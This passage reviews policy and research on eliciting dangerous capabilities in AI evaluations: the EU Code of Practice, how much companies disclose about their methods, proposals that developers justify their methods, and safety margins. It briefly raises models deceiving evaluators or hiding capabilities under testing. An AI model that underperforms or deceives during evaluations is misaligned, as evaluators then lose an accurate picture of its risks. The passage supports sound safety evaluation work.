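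The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has an appendix on elicitation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes. Companies that sign the code must use elicitation that is at least state of the art, minimizes both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and matches what likely misusers could do as well as how people will normally use the model. The examples include fine-tuning, prompts, tools and extra computing time for each answer.

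The "state of the art" can change quickly. In 2025, an evaluator could have cited The Elicitation Game as a good reason to leave out steering, but a year later a different form of steering matched fine-tuning on many of the same kind of models. Matching what likely misusers could do is a more stable standard, and it depends on their access to the model. Anyone can fine-tune or steer a model whose weights are public, so a test limited to prompts would be inadequate. If people can use the model only through a company's website, many attempts with good prompts may fairly approximate what most of them could do.

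The Future of Life Institute compared eight AI companies in November 2025 and found that they differed widely in how much they reported about their elicitation methods. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several, such as repeated attempts and tools. Anthropic and OpenAI also described using versions of the model trained to refuse less. The Institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. A company may do more than it publishes, but outsiders can't judge what a failed test means without knowing which methods were used.

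Listing elicitation methods also doesn't show that they are sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50% on this point. The company promised prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but did not explain why these would match the efforts of someone trying to misuse the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, had already proposed that regulators require such explanations. They list adequate elicitation as one of the core assumptions behind AI evaluations, and argue that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well.

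None of these documents gives a numerical threshold for adequate elicitation. One practical response is to assume that the tests have missed something and leave a margin for it. An example safety framework from METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, calls for both safety margins and state-of-the-art elicitation. Research cited by the AI Security Institute gives a rough idea of how large the margin might have to be. In that research, better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A model that falls just short of a danger threshold under simple prompts could therefore be well past it for a more skilled user.
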